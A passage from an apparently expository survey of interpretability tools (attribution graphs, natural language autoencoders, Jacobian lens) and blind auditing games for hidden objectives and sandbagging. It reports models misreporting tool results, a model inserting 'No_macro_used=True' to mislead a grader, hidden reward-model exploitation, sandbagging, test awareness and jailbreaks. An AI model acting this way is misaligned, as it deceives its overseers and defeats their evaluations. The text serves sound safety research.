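Even some published traces explain only part of the model's behavior. In one case, a user hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words and asked for instructions. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply and objected only after finishing a sentence. The graphs explain well why it spelled out the word. Separate features promoted the individual letters, and nothing combined them into a concept that Haiku could have recognized as dangerous before writing the word. But the graphs don't show why Haiku didn't refuse immediately afterwards, because they leave out inactive features.

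Haiku's eventual objection seemed to depend on features for the start of a new sentence. When the researchers switched these features off with attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused more directly. When they also let attention change, it kept complying. The two tests supported opposite conclusions about what the features do, and the test with frozen attention was misleading.

### Replications on open models

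The joint replication by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, published in August 2025, mostly used much smaller models. By then, users of the Neuronpedia website had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs.

The Dallas result replicated in Gemma 2 2B, which also activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and had shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes matching interventions. With the "capital" step suppressed, the model answered "Texas". With the "Texas" step suppressed, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York, and with a California feature added, it answered "Sacramento". The neuron-based trace of Llama 3.1 8B found much the same groups, so this mechanism has now appeared in three models, using three types of unit. But everyone after the first team knew what to look for, so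 these results don't show how well people could trace the model's reasoning on an unfamiliar prompt.

Addition is a more difficult case. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but the graphs contain only "lookup table" features for particular combinations of numbers. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think that transcoders can split a smooth structure into separate pieces, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. A trace could then give the right output for every pair of numbers but the wrong procedure. Similarly, a loan model that calculates risk on a continuous scale might appear to be matching applicants to stereotypes.

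To predict a word that rhymes with "bent", models seemed to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as features for the right rhyme. Here too, the collaboration couldn't tell whether the models combine several rough rules or the transcoders had split up a single rule. In many other graphs, the researchers couldn't trace the important paths at all because of error nodes.

### How the grouping affects the story

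Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). Patel, Zhang and Hu instead used GPT-5 mini to label each feature and then sort the labels into supernodes. This cost between about 5 and 60 cents per graph, depending on its size.

They compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated. The annotators had grouped an average of 34 features per graph, whereas the full automatic version grouped 208, mostly by making the groups bigger. Given a group's description, a language model could pick out passages that activate the group's features 82% of the time for the human groups and 83% for the automatic ones. So two annotations of the same graph can score about equally well even though one contains six times as many features as the other. The score shows that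 the features in a group belong together, but not that the group includes everything relevant to the output.

On 100 questions like the Dallas one, the automatic method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country 97 times, a good success rate for a task whose answer has a known structure. It missed relevant features in two of the other three graphs, and the third had none left after pruning. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found by hand.

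GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt and the model's three most likely answers while grouping features. It was told to choose how finely to divide them based on the prompt's subject, so Texas might keep its own group while neighboring states shared one. This is sensible, and human annotators do it too, but it allows the annotator's expectations to influence the explanation. An annotator who sees a loan file and the answer "deny" will probably look for credit risk. If features for "poor district" and "district where many immigrants live" then go into a group called "high-risk area", the final diagram will contain no sign of ethnicity.

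Patel and colleagues also searched without a particular question. They annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had another language model select the ten most interesting, and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma completed a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write about the Flathead River. They read this as planning, but report no intervention to test this. People never read most of the graphs, so two out of 1,000 isn't a success rate, but it shows how heavily a striking example can depend on selection.

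### Traces from 2026

Anthropic has since used a graph to investigate why a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, misreported a tool's result in an automated audit. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but Opus reported that it had returned 491. An initial analysis found features related to deception, so the researchers suspected that Opus was deliberately misreporting the result.

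The graph suggests that Opus had already worked out 491 while reading the problem. When it reported the result, one path carried "ends in 92" from the tool's output and another carried "ends in 91" from its own earlier calculation, and the second path had more influence on the answer. Anthropic concludes that the wrong number came from attention to this earlier calculation "rather than any intentional deception". Features for deception and false information became active after Opus had written 491, which Anthropic interprets as the model then recognizing that its report was misleading.

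The trace is a convincing explanation of where 491 came from, but it is less convincing as evidence that Opus had no intention to deceive. Opus's report was false because it claimed that the tool had returned 491, and the trace doesn't explain that claim. Opus could have given its own answer and said that the tool disagreed. Anthropic also publishes only a schematic of the graph and describes no intervention on either path. The later deception features can't have caused a number that Opus had already written, though they could have influenced what it wrote next.

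*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a set of graphs can establish when the tools are weak. It compares graphs from Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, for 30 pairs of prompts. Each pair consisted of a harmless request and an attempt to get around the model's safety training, and four of the attempts succeeded. The main graphs cover only layers 0 to 5 of the model's 32, although the paper also mentions the first ten, and its analysis suggests that computation relevant to safety continues in later layers.

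Wagle and colleagues compared the graphs within each pair on four measures. Only one, "path rerouting", was significantly related to success, with a correlation of 0.46. It measures how much the strength of the main paths changed. But when they ran 500 more pairs, path rerouting was exactly zero for all of them, because the harmless and harmful prompts in these pairs were about unrelated subjects and their graphs had no paths in common to compare.

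The interventions failed too. For each of the four successful attempts, the researchers switched off the three features that had become most active, but the model never went back to refusing. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that targeted interventions improve robustness. Wagle and colleagues suggest that the effect is spread over many features, since the three they switched off made up only about 15% of the new activity. They may also have switched off the wrong ones, because they chose features by how active they were rather than by their effect on the output. The transcoders were also poor substitutes for the model. Without error nodes, the KL divergence between the original and substitute models' predictions, which is zero when they match, rose from 0.0014 to about 47. The error nodes or the layers that the graphs left out could therefore contain almost any explanation of these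 four cases.

### Reasoning models, long prompts and high stakes

A realistic audit would often involve a long file, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and an important decision. Few published traces have even one of these properties. When Neuronpedia added graphs for the reasoning model Qwen3-4B in August 2025, Lin said that prompts were limited to 64 tokens, about 50 words, and that users couldn't yet run interventions on that model. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues listed graphs for prompts with thousands of tokens as an open question.

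Later work on reasoning models mostly traces part of the process. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) graphs how a reasoning model's computation differs from that of its base model, and treats the base model's own computation as background. It avoids error nodes by tracing responses written by a substitute for the reasoning model, but an auditor needs to explain what the real model wrote. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing on selected tokens of the written reasoning and turns the results into compact graphs for whole sentences.

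*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) traces influence between the written steps of four reasoning models' outputs and ignores the layers. It leaves out earlier steps and estimates how the probability of each later step changes. An auditor could use such a method to find the sentence in a long explanation that most affected the verdict, and then build an attribution graph for that sentence. On its own, the method would miss any consideration that the model never wrote down.

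Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku an invented case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku answered "visual disturbances", which can be a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features representing it were active. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct problems that the model had also represented.

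This is close to what an auditor would want: an unstated diagnosis, the evidence for it ranked by strength, and a test of what would happen without it. But the symptoms were textbook ones. In a less obvious case, a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku asked about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. The symptoms in the prompt contributed to the heart failure features, but only weakly to those for acute coronary syndrome. The researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku chose chest pain because it helps distinguish the two conditions, or partly because one of them is dangerous.

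*ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of graphs made from neurons, includes an analysis of harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on Qwen3 32B. There is even less work on decisions about employment or credit. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) outlines a "Causal Auditor" that a recruiter could use to compare two matched résumés and investigate whether a career gap or a name had affected the model's recommendation. The refused loan applicant needs almost exactly this audit, but the paper presents it as a "speculative application".

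## Reading a model's state without tracing its steps

Attribution graphs are meant to recover the whole path to an output, but on most prompts they don't. An auditor of the refused loan could start with the smaller question of whether the model's internal state contains anything about the applicant's ethnicity just before it writes "deny". Several newer tools address questions like this by translating one activation, usually the residual stream at a single layer and token position, into words. They don't show how the model computed that activation or used it afterwards.

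### Describing a vector in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the most ambitious of these tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a pair of language models. The activation verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. If the estimate is close, the description must carry much of the information in the activation.

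Both models have the same architecture as the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, and at one place in the prompt the researchers replace a token's usual vector with the activation, scaled by a constant. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its internal vector at the last token into an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation h. Training tries to minimize

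loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect copy gives 1.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because a language model doesn't normally receive one of its own middle-layer vectors in place of a token. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This training alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

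The two models then train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text. It receives a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller error, and a penalty for drifting too far helps keep its writing readable. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### How a false description can score well

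The loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In early runs without the Opus summaries, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The finished NLAs seem to have avoided this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

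The verbalizer could also copy the text the model was reading. The reconstructor has the same kind of layers as the original model, so it could recompute the activation from the copy, and the auditor would learn nothing new. Descriptions do sometimes quote the context word for word, but they can't copy all of it because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts.

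False details are a more common problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. The name was wrong but would still point the reconstructor towards the right subject. In tests on text of this kind, deleting a false but related claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false and unrelated one, so training may do little to discourage related false claims.

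A description can also leave out what matters most to the decision. Suppose the applicant's ethnicity accounts for 1% of the variation in the bank model's activations. Omitting it would lower the verbalizer's FVE by only about 0.01, even if that 1% changed a close decision from "approve" to "deny".

The warm start also limits what we can conclude from the wording of the descriptions. They read like reports of thoughts partly because Opus 4.5 wrote the first examples while imagining a language model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this introduces unknown biases, which they tried to reduce by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations.

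### How accurate the descriptions are

The researchers tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict some of what an activation should contain. Accuracy improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The Opus NLA did best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest FVE, so when comparing models, a higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean more useful descriptions. The results show that NLAs recover real information, but not that an auditor needs an NLA to get it, because a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks.

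Many individual claims are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract checkable claims about the input text and judge them. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. True claims also contributed more to the reconstruction on average, but this pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

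All these checks apply to claims about the text. An auditor can compare "the file mentions a missed payment" with the file, but she needs an NLA for claims like "the model suspects that the applicant is lying", and she has nothing to compare those with.

### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, and in one conversation the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Across five conversations that each ended in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other.

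The model seemed fixated on guessing the user's native language from very weak cues, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. This is the most convincing of the NLA cases because the training data is evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA. It is also hard to see what direct question would have led the researchers to these examples.

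NLAs also helped the researchers investigate the case in which Opus reported 491 although a tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that Opus had calculated 491 in advance, which the researchers then checked with the attribution graph. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where Opus misreported the tool's result, but not at earlier tokens. In a later audit, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. According to the NLA descriptions, the line was a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned this.

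The most systematic results concern unspoken awareness of being tested. In one test, Opus receives information that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how common this was by sampling 50 tokens from each of Opus's responses and having the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as aware if an automatic grader flagged any of the 50 descriptions. The grader's labels matched human judgments on 97% of 186 descriptions. It flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of real coding work inside Anthropic, and the researchers took that rate as an approximate noise floor. The share of transcripts counted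 as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never expressed awareness in writing.

With only two of 50 transcripts flagged, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary use. But both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so false alarms may be rarer on other subjects. The researchers also changed how likely Opus should be to suspect a test. On six evaluations, pushing its activations towards or away from "this is a test" moved the NLA measure in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within noise.

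These results make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as invention, but the method also misses a lot. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which Opus wrote about being tested, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions taken right next to the sentence where Opus wrote that it suspected a test didn't mention the suspicion. An auditor therefore learns very little from finding no trace of ethnicity in a few descriptions of a loan decision.

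She also couldn't read them all, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an investigator agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that audited a version of the model trained to please reward models while hiding that aim. The agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting known biases in its graders.

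Agents with an NLA identified this root cause more often than agents without one, and could do so without access to the target's training data. SAEs gave no reliable benefit. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that linked the behavior to known reward-model biases. Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about those biases.

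The comparison has some weak points. The researchers had changed an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals, which was probably fair but favors agents that have such evidence. Agents that could search only the pretraining text usually found the fictional study in it almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found. They mainly helped the agents connect a behavior they had already seen to its cause.

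The choice of layer mattered too. The output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while the output of one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them. An auditor who had only the later NLA might have reported a strange liking for chocolate without finding the idea behind it.

### Asking a question about an activation

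Researchers don't choose what an NLA mentions, but they can ask an activation oracle a specific question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?" They train an oracle by giving a language model an activation, a question and the correct answer. Because they need to know the answer, they often use conversations in which an opening instruction determines it. For instance, if the instruction is to talk about quantum mechanics, they can take an activation from later in the conversation and ask what the assistant will talk about. They train some oracles first on a simpler task, such as reproducing the words that came just before the activation.

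Direct questions are useful when an auditor already has a suspicion. She can ask the oracle whether the model represents the applicant as an immigrant, rather than rely on a general description to mention it. But the question also gives the oracle a cue for a plausible guess. If it answers "yes", it may have found the concept in the activation, or it may have learned that the answer to such questions is usually "yes".

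Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from their NLAs and got both unstable and invented answers. Simple changes in wording moved scores up or down by about 10%. One oracle, when asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, gave an invented explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained these oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made the problems worse. NLAs also produce invented claims, but the researchers found the oracles' inventions harder to recognize. They also think unprompted descriptions deserve more weight, since nobody had asked the NLA whether the distressed user was Russian.

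### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a way to read a model's state without using another language model. It builds on the logit lens, an older tool that takes a vector from the middle of a model and converts it to token scores as if it were the final vector. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because models represent information differently at different depths.

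The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in one vector changes after a small change to each number in another. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same position or any later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h from that layer, they compute

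scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the matrix that turns a final vector into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The highest scores belong to the words that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In two models trained to misbehave, the lens also showed relevant words, such as "reward" and "bias" in the model that pleased its graders and "secretly" and "trick" in the one inclined to write malicious code.

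The averaging explains both what the lens is good at and why it can't identify a cause. Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that each unit of strength along one direction in the residual stream raises the logit of "immigrant" by 3 in a fifth of the texts and has no effect on it in the rest. The average effect is 0.6 per unit. If that direction has a strength of 5 on the loan file, "immigrant" scores 3 in the lens, even if the direction has no effect on the choice between "approve" and "deny".

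The lens has other limits. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that fit in a single token. Its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mainly shows the next word. The researchers also found that when they suppress the representations the lens detects, a model struggles with more complex reasoning but can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences. If the bank's model automatically links a postcode to high risk, the link might never appear in the lens.

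In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. Some token positions add a lot of noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort each layer's activations into clusters and calculate a separate Jacobian for each cluster. They then combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. They also change the rules for passing influence backwards through the network and filter out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

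### From a concept's presence to its effect

At best, these tools show that a concept was present at some point in the computation. For a loan refusal, this may be weak evidence of anything improper. Language models infer a great deal about people without being asked, and NLA descriptions often include a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals it. A model that reads applicants' names and addresses might represent their ethnicity on every file, including those it approves, so the auditor needs to know whether the representation changed the answer.

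She can test this by changing the representation and watching the output. An NLA makes such a change easy to specify, because she can edit the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet about the rabbit, this time on Opus 4.6. They took the NLA's description at the end of the first line and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two vectors:

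Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push relative to the length of the original vector. When α was large enough, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were strange. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt one, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus, but it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

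The push may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and applied the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random push. The edit didn't mention which number to write, so this is good evidence that the representation of the reward influenced the choice. However, the behavior itself depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

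Researchers can run similar tests with the J-lens by swapping two concepts in an activation while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, or by removing a concept entirely. In some safety evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and removing their representations could bring out malicious behavior that the model had otherwise concealed.

For the loan, the auditor could edit "applicant from an immigrant district" to "applicant from a wealthy district" and measure the gap between the logits of "deny" and "approve". This would test wealth as well as ethnicity. A cleaner edit would change only the word "immigrant", but the reconstructor might still alter related concepts she didn't mention. She would also need to compare the result with random pushes of the same size and try the same edit on approved files. If only the refused applicant's answer changed, she would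 have good reason to think the concept mattered in that decision, but she still wouldn't know how it affected the outcome.

### Why two large teams changed direction

These readouts have become more prominent as two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once described the field's goal as a "highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

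Google DeepMind's team explained its change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published on December 1, 2025. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an SAE could rebuild activations. In hindsight they consider this a mistake, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong.

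Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model recognized the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single vector for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), whose team was impressed by what this simple method could do, used the case to argue for choosing concrete safety problems and measuring whether a method helps with them. Near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach to the team, but they don't rule out that it could work with more time, and they don't want everyone to stop pursuing it.

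Anthropic's team announced its own shift a year later, and Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, developers need ways to monitor that thinking from the inside. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A tool that can show this within days is more useful to an investigator than a complete theory of the model that may take a decade.

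But a decision to work on something else isn't evidence that full decomposition will fail. In the discussion below DeepMind's post, one commenter objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely start from a plan for how they will be useful, and asked readers to imagine requiring one from Newton or Darwin. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Their dispute is partly about how much understanding safety requires, which SAE results can't settle.

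Another, more technical argument for continuing comes from Cammarata, who thinks researchers turned to substitutes such as SAEs because they misread the early evidence and concluded that networks were too tangled to study directly. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included, and understanding individual neurons is still far from understanding a decision. But if the estimates hold up, DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs is weaker evidence against tracing a model's own parts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in this work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's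 *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

Readouts also have a limit that better training may not remove. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a verbalizer may be unable to put some of a model's information into words. For example, a model might be unable to describe its own hidden trigger even though a mechanistic tool could detect it. An NLA also can't show how a model combines information across layers or what procedure it follows. If a description mentioned both house prices and ethnicity, the auditor still wouldn't know which one had led to the refusal.

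Researchers are already combining the two approaches. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons using J-lens readouts, example passages and automatic descriptions. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

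## Blind audits by human teams

Unlike the researchers behind most published traces, an auditor of a real decision can't choose the example and doesn't know what to look for. A blind auditing game tests auditors under similar conditions. A red team trains a model to have a flaw, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing how it was trained. Because the red team knows the flaw, it can grade the blue team's conclusions.

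### A model that pleases its graders

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reports a game built around the model that put chocolate in soup. The model is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models. The red team rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them and for keeping quiet about why, and held back the other five as a check. The model exploited those five in 45% of the cases where it could, compared with 17% for ordinary Haiku, so it seems to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

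Four teams audited the model. They had about a day to look for anything concerning, then one or two more days to explain why the model often ended its poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. To pass, a team had to attribute this behavior to biases in the reward model and identify more than 90% of the 52 biases.

Three of the teams, all from Anthropic, received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. Two of them could use SAEs, and the third agreed not to. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic and could only prompt the model. The three teams with training data passed, and the fourth failed.

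The fastest solution took one researcher 90 minutes. He gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features most active at the end of it. After checking almost 200, he found one for reward-model biases. The passages that activated this feature most included some of the invented documents, which explained the rest.

The other SAE team took 31 researcher-hours to make the same discovery. Its members cataloged the model's odd habits and used prefill attacks, in which they wrote the start of the model's reply so that it would continue in a revealing way. They then wrote a prompt listing the habits they had found, and the bias feature was the eighth most active feature on that prompt.

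The team without SAEs needed 10 researcher-hours. It also used prefill attacks. Across hundreds of samples, the model sometimes mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it found the documents through a fictional person's name that recurred in them.

The team without training data worked for more than 70 researcher-hours and identified less than 15% of the behaviors. It came close at times, such as when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10 and got an average of 8.5. But the team couldn't rule out simpler explanations, such as the developers having trained each odd habit directly. The other teams could check this in the training data.

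### What the data and the SAEs contributed

Anthropic concluded that access to the training data "proved crucial". The comparison between the last two teams supports this. The team without SAEs had the weights but used them only to prompt the model, so the main difference in what the two teams used was the data, although their members also had different experience.

The data was not strictly necessary, because prefill attacks could reveal the Oxford study without it, and the model could list all 52 biases when asked about that study by name. The data was not sufficient either. In a playtest before the game, a researcher with a prototype of the model and the same access as the SAE teams failed to find the objective in nine hours.

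The data would probably be less useful in a real audit. About one document in 10,000 in the sample stated the cause of the model's behavior outright, but if a bank's model has learned from thousands of old loan files to score applicants from certain postcodes lower, there may be no such document.

The SAEs' contribution is harder to judge. After the game, Marks and colleagues tried semantic search, in which a small open model ranks the training documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When they used the fastest researcher's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The SAE may therefore have matched one text about misbehaving AI with another, without revealing anything the model had learned. The organizers had also planned only one trial with SAEs, and split the team in two after one member solved the game before most of his colleagues were awake.

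SAEs succeeded in some cases where the search failed. For example, searching with a recipe that contains out-of-place chocolate returns more recipes, but the SAE features for the bias are active while the model writes such a recipe.

The researchers also used SAEs to examine individual outputs, which is the closest this study comes to auditing a single decision. They took a response with an odd passage, strengthened and weakened each feature, and measured how this changed the passage's probability. Bias features ranked near the top. Anthropic presents this as showing that these features cause the model to add chocolate, but the paper is more cautious. For some biases, strengthening a bias feature made the odd passage less likely, and the researchers didn't know why. The ranking worked well when they changed the features by large amounts and ignored whether the effect was positive or negative.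 They chose these settings knowing which features they wanted to find, and weren't sure the settings would work elsewhere.

### An open copy of the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Marks and colleagues had found that the original sometimes revealed the biases when it wrote the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of samples) or continued a text about "the assistant" (11.4%). The replication almost never revealed them in either case.

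An SAE was more promising. The researchers looked at the 20 features most active on the token that introduces the assistant's reply. One was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or telling the user to vote. Goodfire had trained this SAE on the original Llama, so unlike the SAEs in the first game, it was not trained on the invented documents.

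It is less clear that an auditor would have recognized the feature's importance. The feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text in the original Llama, so its usual label would suggest chemistry, not reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew about the biases and didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a blind team.

### Models that underperform on purpose

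In December 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). The paper describes a game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides how capable it is. The game had two rounds, each with five models, two of them sandbagging and three benign. The red team had a password that restored each sandbagger's performance, so it could prove that the model had been holding back.

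One blue team of three or four people judged all ten models. It had the models' weights and test transcripts, plus a weaker model it knew was benign. For each model, it estimated the probability of sandbagging overall and on each task.

In the practice round, the team had 40 person-hours and used only transcripts and prompts. It caught one sandbagger, whose code contained errors that looked deliberate. It gave the other a 49% chance of sandbagging, too low to count as a detection, and put all the benign models at 30% or less.

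The main round was much harder. The team had 160 person-hours and could also read the models' activations, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It rated all three benign models above 90%. One of these, Yew, was in effect a copy of the benign model the team used for comparison. The team had expected Yew to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious. The team rated Cedar, a sandbagger, at 25% and described it as "the only model that should be deployed". The ratings may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team had to rate every sandbagger at least 90% to win.

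The one correct verdict rested partly on a mistake. A model called Oak sandbagged only on a set of hacking exercises. The team gave a 75% chance that it was sandbagging there, but a 92% chance that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning puzzles, where it wasn't. If asked to explain one of Oak's wrong answers to a puzzle, the team would probably have blamed sandbagging.

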